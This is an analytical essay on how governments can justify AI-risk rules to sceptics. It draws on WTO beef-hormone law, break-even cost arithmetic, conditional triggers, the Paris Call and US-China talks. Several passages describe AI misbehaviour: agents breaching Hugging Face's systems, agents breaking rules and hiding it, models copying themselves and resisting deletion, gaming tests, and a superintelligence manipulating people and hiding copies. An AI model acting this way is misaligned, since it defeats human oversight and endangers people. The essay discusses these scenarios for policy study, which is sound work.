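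Trump's most consistent reason was competition with China. He told reporters on 10 September that the United States was about a year ahead and would be in "a very bad position" if it lost. By itself, this reason concerns the disadvantages of restraint and doesn't address how dangerous AI is. It also fails Forst's reciprocity test as a reason for outsiders, since a Brazilian may not care which country wins. A better argument would be that China will build the same systems anyway, so American restraint would barely reduce the danger. Brazilians could accept that as a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but not as a reason to reject a joint limit or monitoring. A one-year lead would also leave some time for safety tests.

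Trump did not reject every safeguard. On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, he said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, 2026). Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports an agreement with company leaders on 29 September that includes internal and external reviews. In November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) covered an interview in which he called the dangers manageable and said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. "Manageable" is a more moderate claim about the risk than "hoax", but he still needs to explain who will manage the risk and how.

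On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports of his next sentence differ. Business Standard reports that he opposed any form of "robust regulation", as does IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which cites White House pool reports. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", and *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also reports a vow to oppose "globalist" efforts. If he opposes only globalist rules, he could still support strict American ones. Opposing all robust regulation would rule out most ways of managing the bad elements.

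The administration has therefore done more about monitoring than about giving reasons. Besides the September accord, there is a June executive order, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes as providing for a 30-day security analysis before the most powerful models are released. But Trump did not use any of these statements to give an estimate, explain why the danger is low or say what evidence would change his mind. The chip rule makes the silence harder to defend. Because Washington perceives a danger from China, it restricts what companies in Malaysia and Brazil may do, so it can't consistently treat a foreigner's request for reasons about AI as an intrusion.

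### A better case for rejection

Informed critics have offered better arguments than the president's, including that predictions of disaster have a poor record. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* recalls a 1964 warning that the world had entered an age of famine, and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, when COVID-19 killed seven million. The pandemic is a weak example because the figure of seven million includes only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Some predicted disasters also don't happen because people act on the warnings, as plant breeders did by developing more productive wheat and rice. Still, a government may reasonably start from a low estimate of the risk when a new warning resembles many that proved wrong.

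Other critics focus on the response to the risk. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so he thinks it makes little sense to regulate it as one technology. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* also takes COVID-19 as a warning. It argues that panic is a particular danger because states get little feedback when they act to prevent a catastrophe, since officials can describe failures as necessities and make others bear the consequences.

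The comparison with the pandemic is better evidence about rules than about risk, since someone can believe both that governments closed schools for far too long and that the virus killed millions. It gives the third country good reason to insist that any cap have clear limits and regular reviews, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

Lind supports his view by quoting a post in which Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, points out that prosecutors can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products. But Khan also says in the post that governments "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws. Existing law also works largely by punishing harm after it occurs. That deters ordinary recklessness, but it would come too late if the harm were extinction.

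*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs three sceptical arguments from the media and concludes that each falls short. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so a sceptic may want to check the reconstructions, but they are fair enough to be useful to a government that rejects the risk.

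The distraction argument resembles Lennard's complaint that present harms are neglected, with the further claim that talk of extinction increases hype and lets executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT explains the investment better than talk of extinction does, and that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Their evidence ends in 2024, so it has little bearing on the autumn of 2026. The distraction argument also does not establish whether the danger is real.

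According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. We already have reasons to reduce these, so we needn't devote many resources to AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act responsibly and still create a danger together. If that also counts as human frailty, the argument becomes trivial, because every technological disaster would then be a result of frailty. We may also need research on AI takeover to learn which failings matter most.

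The checkpoints argument seems the most promising. Before an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons, manipulate people and hide copies of itself. Their reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than humans at nearly everything. A sceptic can answer that real systems would have uneven abilities, and that people would probably catch the weaker systems first.

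Their stronger point is that a checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence works only if people recognise that a system is about to become dangerous and then agree to stop. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

A government can still respectably argue that alarms are often wrong, disaster would require many failures in a row, and hasty rules are hard to undo, so it is better to watch closely and step in when needed. It could reasonably refuse the ban on these grounds. But a government that relies on checkpoints has to know when developers reach one and be able to stop them, which commits it to most of what the reciprocal burden requires.

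### What proponents owe for delay

A ban also exposes people to risk. If larger models would have helped to find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, some patients will die waiting for it. Patients can ask the coalition for the same things Peruvians can ask of the minister: an estimate of the harm with reasons, an account of what evidence would change that estimate, and continued monitoring of the ban's effects.

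Suppose the cap lasts three years and delays medical advances that would save 100,000 lives a year, so that 300,000 more people die. If the risk of extinction is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, the expected loss is about 9.6 million of the eight billion people now alive. The cap would then have to remove about 3% of the risk to save as many lives as are lost through delay. If the risk is 20%, it would have to remove only about 0.02% of it. This calculation can't justify the ban, for the reasons given earlier, but it shows why the harm from delay matters far more to people with low estimates. If a coalition gives no figure for that harm, it omits the information its critics most need.

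The coalition should also bear a fair share of the costs. It could give the third country cheap access to existing models, pay for medical AI that stays below the cap, and compensate workers and companies that lose income. Money won't help patients who die waiting, so the coalition should first look for ways to let medical research continue. A state that wrongly permits a catastrophe could not compensate anyone afterwards, so it has to meet its burden before the training run begins.

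## How trade law tests measures against disputed risks

Trade lawyers have long dealt with disputes much like the one between the coalition and the minister. One country bans a food import it thinks is dangerous, and the exporting country replies that the food is safe. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on rules for such cases in the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which took effect in 1995. Sanitary measures protect people and animals, and phytosanitary measures protect plants.

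The agreement covers pests, diseases and harmful substances in food, not AI, so its tests apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is useful because WTO judges have had to work out what a state must show to others that deny the risk. The agreement applies to states that restrict trade to avoid a danger, unlike the due diligence duties discussed earlier, which apply to states that permit a dangerous activity.

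Suppose a member of the coalition bans online AI services that run on models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The company in the third country sells such services, and the minister objects to the ban.

### Who has to prove what

Each WTO member may decide how much protection it wants, even if this is more than international standards provide. Article 5.1 requires the member to base its measure on a risk assessment, which can come from another country or an international organisation. Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when there is too little scientific evidence for an assessment.

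An importing country must explain, if an exporting country asks, any measure that hampers the exporter's trade and does not follow an international standard. The burden of proof matters only if the exporter brings a case. A panel hears the case first, and the WTO's Appellate Body hears appeals on points of law. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body ruled that the panel had wrongly put the burden on the importing country from the start. The exporter must first present a case strong enough to win if unanswered, and only then does the importing country have to defend its measure.

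In the AI example, the importing country would have to explain the ban if the minister asked. But to have the ban struck down, the minister would need to do more than call the danger a hoax, and would have to present evidence and arguments that no risk assessment reasonably supports the ban.

### The beef hormones dispute

Some farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. By 1988 the European Communities, now the European Union (EU), had banned six hormones for this purpose, along with imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada considered the meat safe and took the dispute to the WTO in 1996.

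In January 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban. Most of the studies the EU relied on had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not cover residues in meat. The EU also feared that farmers would misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that a country may consider this danger, because it may consider harm "in the real world where people live and work and die". But it found that the EU had never properly assessed the danger. There was almost no evidence on one of the hormones, melengestrol acetate, because the United States and Canada had withheld their studies as confidential.

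The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States and Canada to retaliate against European goods worth about 117 million US dollars and 11 million Canadian dollars a year. The EU meanwhile commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it made the ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanent and the ban on the other five provisional, and argued that the sanctions should end. The Office of the United States Trade Representative disagreed, telling the Appellate Body in its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008) that the EU seemed to have "stopped pretending that a scientific basis exists" for banning the five.

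A second panel rejected the EU's scientific case, but the Appellate Body reversed its findings in *United States* (2008). The panel had applied the wrong tests and had consulted two scientists whose affiliations compromised its impartiality. According to WTO (2008), the EU concluded that a country could challenge an international standard without having the scientists behind that standard advise the panel. By the same reasoning, if the importing country relied on the UN panel's work on AI, judges should not ask Bengio whether that work was sound.

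The Appellate Body found the facts too contested to decide whether the new ban was lawful. The WTO refused to reject either the ban or the sanctions, according to the subtitle of ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*.

### Theoretical uncertainty

Scientists can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone. The Appellate Body held in 1998 that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk that a country can assess under Article 5.1, because some of it always remains. The risk must be ascertainable, meaning there is some way to find out whether it exists. But the Appellate Body refused to set a minimum size for the risk or to require countries to express it as a number.

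One of the panel's experts, Dr Lucier, had estimated that of every million women in America and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body still ruled against the ban, objecting that Lucier had not based the figure on studies of hormone residues in meat. It did not say that a risk of one in a million was too low.

The statement that nobody can rule out human extinction from AI would fail this test. An unexplained estimate would probably fail too, however high. The sceptics' 0.12% in the 2023 collaboration is 1,200 times Lucier's figure, but that would not make up for the lack of a study of the particular danger.

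The breach of Hugging Face is better evidence, because it shows that the risk of AI agents breaking into a company's systems is ascertainable. But the agents were OpenAI's, and the importing country wants to ban services based on a weaker model from another company. This evidence would resemble the studies showing that hormones can cause cancer, which were relevant but did not deal with meat. The importing country would need tests of the third country's model, or good reasons to expect it to behave as OpenAI's agents did.

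Nobody has shown that a model of this size could take control from humanity, and stronger models have been in use for over a year. A ban on it based on the risk of extinction would therefore probably fail. A ban on services from a much more capable model would have a better chance if tests had shown that model evading its developers' control.

### Respected minority opinions

A risk assessment may rely on a minority scientific view. The Appellate Body observed in 1998 that governments usually rely on mainstream opinion, but that equally responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected sources". It thought this especially likely to be reasonable when a risk is life-threatening and seems imminent. In 2008 it added that the minority view must be rigorous enough for other scientists to recognise it as legitimate science, even if they do not accept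 it as correct.

This rule would help the importing country a good deal. Hinton and Bengio are plainly qualified to speak about neural networks, and the minister could not defeat the ban just by showing that most researchers give lower estimates than Hinton's. The second hormones panel had erred in a similar way by often siding with the majority of its experts.

Lucier's example shows that a source's reputation is still not enough. Hinton has said that his 10% to 20% figure is not a prediction, so the importing country could hardly present it as the result of a rigorous method. The UN panel's brief on the breach would meet the test more easily because it sets out its evidence, but it does not predict a severe loss of control.

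It is also unclear which community's standards would apply. Toxicologists broadly agree on how to study a chemical, even when they disagree about the results. The debate about AI catastrophe draws on machine learning researchers, forecasters and philosophers, and an argument that one group finds rigorous may look like speculation to another. Judges could therefore decide the case by choosing which group's standards to apply.

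### Coherent reasoning instead of correctness

In 2008 the Appellate Body explained how judges should review a risk assessment. They should not ask whether it is correct, but whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it. The review has four steps:

1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source.
3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions.
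4. Check that the conclusions give enough support to the measure.

Judges may consult experts at each step, but should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the risk assessor. Three of the panel's experts agreed that there was no appreciable risk of cancer from meat containing oestradiol-17β. The Appellate Body replied that whether the risk existed was not for the panel or its experts to determine.

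In the dispute about oestradiol-17β, the EU thought that the hormone could damage genes and that no safe dose could be identified. The United States and Canada thought that there was a safe dose and that the residues in meat fell below it. Another expert, Dr Cogliano, said that the evidence had not demonstrated either view, and that the two sides were interpreting it with different assumptions. Judges would have had to choose between those assumptions to decide who was right, but not to decide whether the EU had reasoned coherently from respectable evidence.

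The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration also started from different assumptions, so this kind of review suits the AI dispute well. Judges could not reject the importing country's assessment merely because it assumed that progress might be sudden. They would check how far its evidence supported each conclusion:

| Conclusion in the assessment | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
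| Current AI agents sometimes break rules and hide it | Pass | Outside investigators examined the agents' records |
| More capable agents might escape human control | Probably pass | It extends observed behaviour and claims only a possibility |
| More capable agents will probably escape control | Probably fail | No evidence yet supports "probably" over "possibly" |
| Humanity could never recover from this | Fail | It rests on theory about systems that nobody has observed |

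These results are close to those of the stricter accessibility test, but trade law also requires that the conclusions support the measure. Evidence that agents break into computers would support security conditions, or a ban on services that let agents act unsupervised online. It would give much less support to a ban on a translation service that runs on the same model.

Article 5.5 also bars a country from setting arbitrarily different levels of protection for comparable risks if the result is discrimination or disguised protection for its own producers. The first hormones panel asked why the EU banned the hormones but allowed carbadox, a growth promoter for pigs that was also suspected of causing cancer. The Appellate Body found the difference unjustified but did not consider the ban disguised protectionism. A coalition member would have more trouble than the EU did explaining why it banned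 the third country's services while its own companies sold stronger models.

### Provisional measures

Article 5.7 lets a country act before it can complete a risk assessment, on four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient for an assessment.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information it has.
3. It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment.
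4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Disagreement among scientists does not by itself make the evidence insufficient. Japan lost a WTO case on this point in 2003 (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, Japan accepted American apples only from inspected orchards surrounded by buffer zones. It argued that even if the evidence did not fully justify these rules, they were valid as provisional measures. But scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years, and there was plenty of evidence about whether ripe, healthy apples could spread it. The judges held that Japan's remaining doubts did not make this evidence insufficient.

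Evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient. The second hormones panel had required a "critical mass" of new findings that challenged the fundamentals of existing knowledge. The Appellate Body found this too strict and held that new evidence from a respected source need only cast doubt on whether the older evidence still allows an objective assessment. The EU had pointed to a test for oestradiol, 100 times as sensitive as earlier ones, that found lower natural levels in young children than scientists had assumed. A small extra dose from meat might therefore matter more to them.

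The AI ban fits Article 5.7 much better than Article 5.1, because nobody can yet fully assess the risk of extinction and the breach provides some pertinent information. The importing country would have to say what it still needed to know, pay for research or tests, and set a date for review, perhaps soon after the UN panel's report in May 2027. If the company refused to let outsiders test its model, the importing country could restrict the service provisionally while it sought the missing evidence. In 1998 the EU had not invoked Article 5.7, so pointing out that others had withheld their studies of melengestrol acetate did not help its case.

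The third condition is the hardest to meet. The Appellate Body described insufficient evidence as a temporary state, lasting only until the country obtains the evidence it needs. Tests can show whether a particular model copies itself or hides its actions, but they may never show how a superintelligence would behave, so a ban that depended on answering this question could last indefinitely. The EU's provisional ban of 2003 was still in force two decades later. A provisional restriction on AI would be easier to defend if it depended on questions that researchers could answer before the review.

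### Criticisms of the tests

One criticism is that the tests favour dangers that scientists can isolate and measure. The Appellate Body has said that countries need not quantify a risk, but showing that a risk is specific and ascertainable is much easier with a laboratory study than with an argument about how society might change. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues that applying these requirements to every dispute would sometimes violate a country's right to choose its own level of protection. The EU, for example, wanted no avoidable risk from added hormones, but could not act on that preference until it had evidence about residues in meat. A country that wanted no avoidable risk of extinction from AI would face the same obstacle, and the evidence might come too late.

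The tests also give judges some power over values. Because of inductive risk, deciding whether evidence "sufficiently" supports a ban is partly a value judgement. The European Court of Justice largely left that judgement to European lawmakers when it upheld the hormone ban in 1990 against a challenge from makers of veterinary medicines. WTO judges examined the scientific basis more closely and rejected the ban in 1998. Under the 2008 ruling, WTO judges should not look for the best science, which reduced their power, but they still decide which science is respectable. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, partly because it thought the judges had exceeded their authority, and in December 2019 the body lost the ability to hear appeals.

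The rulings did not end the hormones dispute either. In a 2009 deal, the EU kept its ban but agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to wind down its sanctions. The US government's page lists the second case, *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, as "Concluded", though neither side had persuaded the other about whether the meat was safe. This is a reason not to expect legal tests to produce agreement. But the tests did make the EU improve its evidence, since it commissioned the 17 studies after losing in 1998.

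### Where the analogy fails

If WTO judges wrongly reject a food ban, some people may fall ill or die, but their government can reinstate the ban when better evidence appears. Nobody could correct a similar mistake about extinction. The Appellate Body told panels to bear in mind that responsible governments act with "prudence and precaution" when damage to health is irreversible. A proponent of AI rules could reasonably argue that extinction calls for even more precaution than cancer. But the Appellate Body also held that precaution does not remove the need for a risk assessment. The prospect of extinction is therefore a stronger argument for provisional measures based on limited evidence than for measures based on no evidence.

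The other difference is who bears the harm. The agreement lets each country decide how much protection it wants within its own territory. Europeans who avoid hormone-treated beef escape its risks no matter how much Americans eat, which is why the two sides could go on disagreeing for decades. A ban on AI services does not protect a country in this way. If the model escaped control in the third country, it could kill people in the importing country even if nobody there had ever used it. The ban might slow development by reducing the company's income, but this is a weak and indirect defence against extinction.

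The ban would therefore work better as protection against harms the service causes its users, such as leaked data or damaged computer systems. To reduce the risk of extinction, the coalition needs a rule about training, like the cap, which would apply inside the third country. Trade law respects a government's choice of how much risk to accept partly because that choice governs what enters its own market, but with the cap the coalition would be choosing for the third country's people as well.

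## Rules that people with different estimates can each accept

The minister may never accept the coalition's estimate, however good the tests and assessors become. The coalition could then look for rules the third country has reason to accept anyway. On convergence views, people may each accept a rule for reasons the others reject. Legal scholars have a related idea about how people who disagree reach such rules in practice.

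### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the theory that justifies it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Many people want laws that protect endangered species, for example. Some think humans have duties to nature, some value stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Legislators who had to decide which reason was right might never pass such a law. When people can't agree on something abstract, Sunstein suggests that they try to agree on something more specific.

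The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a famous example of people agreeing on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, provided that nobody asked them why.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They were writing about two camps of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about advanced AI in the longer term. In their view, an incompletely theorised agreement makes sense when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They thought the two camps could work together on four subjects:

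- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- military uses of AI
- disinformation
- protecting people from manipulation and opaque surveillance

Both camps already wanted AI policy, whereas the minister may prefer no rule at all. The minister can also deny that the problem is urgent, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes urgency. The coalition therefore has to find a problem that the minister also wants to solve, because using sanctions to get the minister's signature would not justify the rule.

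### What a rule may cost

How much should someone be willing to give up for a rule that makes extinction less likely? If they care about nothing else the rule does, their break-even cost is

*C* = *p* × *f* × *V*,

where *p* is their estimate of the risk, *f* is the share of the risk that the rule removes, and *V* is the value they place on avoiding the loss.

Three officials might hold estimates from the range that the 2022 tournament produced: 12% for the coalition's negotiator, 3% for a neighbouring government's envoy, and 0.38% for the minister. All three think a given rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and they value avoiding extinction at 100 units. The most they should give up for the rule is therefore 1.2, 0.3 and 0.038 units respectively. The negotiator's limit is about 32 times the minister's, and all three will accept the rule only if it requires them to give up less than 0.038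 units.

Now suppose the rule also prevents some cyberattacks, which all three officials value at 0.5 units. Each can add that to what they would pay:

| Official | Estimate | Limit for extinction risk alone | Limit with fewer cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | 12% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Envoy | 3% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Minister | 0.38% | 0.038 | 0.538 |

All three can now accept a rule that costs up to 0.538 units, fourteen times the earlier limit, without changing their estimates. The negotiator's limit is only about three times the minister's. A rule that costs 0.25 units is now well within all three limits. The minister would have refused it before, and would now support it almost entirely because of the cyberattacks.

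The coalition can't use the shared benefit to justify everything it wants, because each part of a package needs its own justification. Suppose a package combines security checks with a halt to large training runs. The checks impose a burden of 0.1 units and prevent all the cyberattacks, while the halt imposes a burden of 0.4 units and provides all the reduction in extinction risk. The total of 0.5 units is within the minister's limit, but the minister would do better to accept only the checks, since the halt is worth just 0.038 units to the third country. If the coalition refused to separate the two, it would be using the minister's interest in security as leverage.

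Real officials would also disagree about *f* and *V*. Someone who thinks a ban would make catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would give *f* a negative value. A higher estimate of the risk would then make them like the ban less.

### Which proposals need a high estimate

Real proposals can be sorted in the same way, by how much they depend on a high estimate of extinction risk. A proposal depends heavily on a high estimate if it imposes large burdens and does little for people who aren't worried about extinction.

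| Proposal | What it offers someone with a low estimate | Main costs | Dependence on a high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warning of break-ins and faulty products | Staff time and embarrassment | Very low |
| Outside testing | Fewer faults in systems that people rely on | Delay, and access to company secrets | Low |
| Security requirements | Protection against theft and sabotage | Engineering work and slower research | Low |
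| Licensing | A way to remove careless companies | Fewer new competitors, more official discretion | Medium |
| A pause | Time to adapt to job losses | Delayed medicines and lost income | High |
| A ban on superintelligence | Protection against extreme concentration of power | The benefits of the most capable systems | Very high |

A proposal's place on this list can change with its details. Tests for cyberattack skills are useful to any government, whereas months of testing for a model's hidden wish to seize power would appeal mainly to people who already fear it. A licence that requires good security is similar to the cheaper measures, but one that requires proof that a model can never escape control would in practice be a ban, since nobody can supply that proof.

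Some people who reject the risk may find a ban on superintelligence easy to accept. A minister who thinks nobody will build such a system this century gives up little by promising not to build one. But enforcement would burden the company in the third country immediately, because the coalition's cap would stop it from training a model far weaker than superintelligence.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) sort emergency measures in a similar way in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They imagined crises involving loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and rated what a government would need to be able to do in each, without estimating how likely the crises were. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. Only the very worst scenarios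 specifically required the power to contain computing hardware, models, their deployment and infrastructure. This was a small pilot in which the team itself rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the ranking is only an illustration. But it suggests that a government can choose some of its preparations before it settles on an estimate of the risk.

A low estimate can also justify more preparation than people expect. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national risk assessment leaves out risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year and emerging risks more than two years away. The minister's 0.38%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times Britain's minimum. A minister who used the same minimum could not call the risk too unlikely to plan for, though the two-year limit might still exclude it.

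### Rules that wait for an observation

The coalition and the minister could also agree now on a costly rule that takes effect only if something specific happens. AI companies have adopted voluntary versions, which they call if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability and promises certain safeguards if its models develop it. Nobody has to predict whether or when that will happen.

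The observation that triggers a rule should be diagnostic, meaning much more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose the trigger is an independent test in which a model copies itself to outside computers and resists deletion. The negotiator and the minister agree that testers would have an 80% chance of seeing this within three years if larger models were going to cause a catastrophe, and a 2% chance otherwise. The result is 40 times as likely if the danger is real.

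If testers see it, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, raises the minister's estimate from 0.38% to about 13% and the negotiator's from 12% to about 85%. They still disagree widely, but the minister's break-even cost for a rule that removes a tenth of the risk has risen from 0.038 to 1.3 units, slightly above the negotiator's original break-even cost.

The minister can also agree to such a rule at little expected cost, because on these figures they see only a 2% chance that it will ever take effect. If the rule would cost 1.2 units once in force, its expected cost today is less than 0.03 units.

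If the trigger doesn't occur, both sides have to count that as evidence too. If three years of thorough testing find nothing, the negotiator's estimate should fall from 12% to about 2.7%, and the coalition should give up some of the rules it defended with the higher figure. The minister has no reason to accept alarming results if the coalition would explain away every reassuring one.

Few real observations will be this clear. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration expected even evidence of this kind to change their estimates only a little. A useful trigger also has to meet some practical conditions:

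- It has not happened already. The breach of Hugging Face would be a poor trigger now, since both sides have already drawn their conclusions from it.
- Both sides trust the testers, and have agreed on how many successes in how many attempts will count.
- Developers can't easily avoid it, for example by training a model to behave well only in that test.

The need for an exact threshold is a serious problem. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can prevent joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. AI companies' published thresholds also differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a company has crossed its own. A conditional rule between states would therefore need its own testers with a right of access, which is one reason to agree on testing first.

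It also matters whether a conditional rule restricts development until evidence of safety appears or permits it until evidence of danger appears. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. That is a rule of the first kind, and it restricts everyone from the start. A rule of the second kind requires the minister to give up almost nothing at first. The two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of waiting for evidence, and a low estimate of the risk is a reason to prefer the second kind of rule.

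### The Paris Call

In November 2026, governments and companies with different views of AI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, produced at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. The full text, given in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, without ranking them. It also says that outside evaluation would build trust and help more people adopt AI. A government that fears extinction could therefore sign it for the sake of safety, while one that wants to sell more software could sign it to increase adoption.

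The signatories mostly chose measures from the top of the earlier table. They promise a common framework for evaluating models, publication of findings that aren't sensitive, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. This last promise is fairly specific and would be useful even to a company that worried only about faulty products.

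Other parts fit Stix and Maas's warning that an agreement may settle on vague principles instead of policies, hiding the disagreement without changing anything. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which makes their duty depend on the risk estimate they disagree about. A company that puts the risk near zero can decide that little testing is proportionate. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". According to the subtitle of Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, there are no shared risk limits. The text therefore sets no point at which anyone must stop.

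Even the official versions of the declaration differ. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the points of consensus from the discussions, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out. Canada's version lists six governments and ten companies and describes the list as open. The Dutch version adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI.

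The Paris Call is also a weak test of whether people who reject the risk assessment will accept shared rules, because the most prominent of them did not sign it. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. A formal "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was announced two days later, and the White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that, according to the White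 House, the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Agreeing on a name doesn't commit either leader to a view of the danger.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but does not describe them. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), only Xi calls for keeping AI under human control. In the longer Chinese-language account, Trump proposes more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy, but does not repeat Xi's words about control.

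Bessent described something narrower the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These rules differ because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but one strike may not be a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

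Human control of major attacks is still a very good subject for an incompletely theorised agreement, and military AI was on Stix and Maas's list. A president who thinks extinction is a hoax still has an ordinary reason to want such control, because no commander wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Rivalry need not prevent an agreement either. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" in the same week that Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips for China. If the two governments wrote the rule down and defined a major operation, they would provide a real example of a shared rule without a shared risk estimate. So far they have only described a common aim, and it covers only military uses, so a company could let a civilian system escape human control without violating it.

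### Whether shared rules would be strong enough

Someone who accepts the 12% estimate can object that these rules do far too little. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk leaves 10.8%, which people would not accept from an aeroplane. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this objection some support, because it suggests that measures useful in almost every scenario are seldom decisive. Mobilising institutions could stop a crisis by itself in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system could do so in 32%.

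A stronger rule helps only if states adopt it. Suppose a ban would remove 80% of the risk but has a one in ten chance of adoption. On average it removes 8%, less than a shared rule that removes 10% and that everyone will sign. This comparison holds whatever the estimate of the risk, since the estimate multiplies both sides. A coalition that favors the ban can also sign the shared rule, bind its own companies more strictly and keep arguing for the ban, unless it has reason to think the weaker rule would make others complacent. If the high estimates are right and nobody can be persuaded in time, shared rules will still fail, and no choice of rule removes this drawback of insisting on justification.

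### Whether triggers would come in time

Conditional rules also face the evidence dilemma, because the clearest sign of danger may come too late to act on. If testing takes two months and governments need four more to enforce an order, a trigger must appear at least six months before the danger to be useful. Earlier signs are usually weaker evidence. A sign that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise the minister's estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%, enough to justify a cost of 0.19 units but not a halt.

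Governments can set several triggers for action. An early, ambiguous sign could bring more frequent tests and closer monitoring, and a later, clearer one could stop training. A company's refusal to allow a test could also count as a trigger, so that nobody gains by hiding the result. Governments can also plan their response in advance. Mengesha and colleagues ask officials to imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers. Officials should already know who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. They can answer those questions without thinking the event likely.

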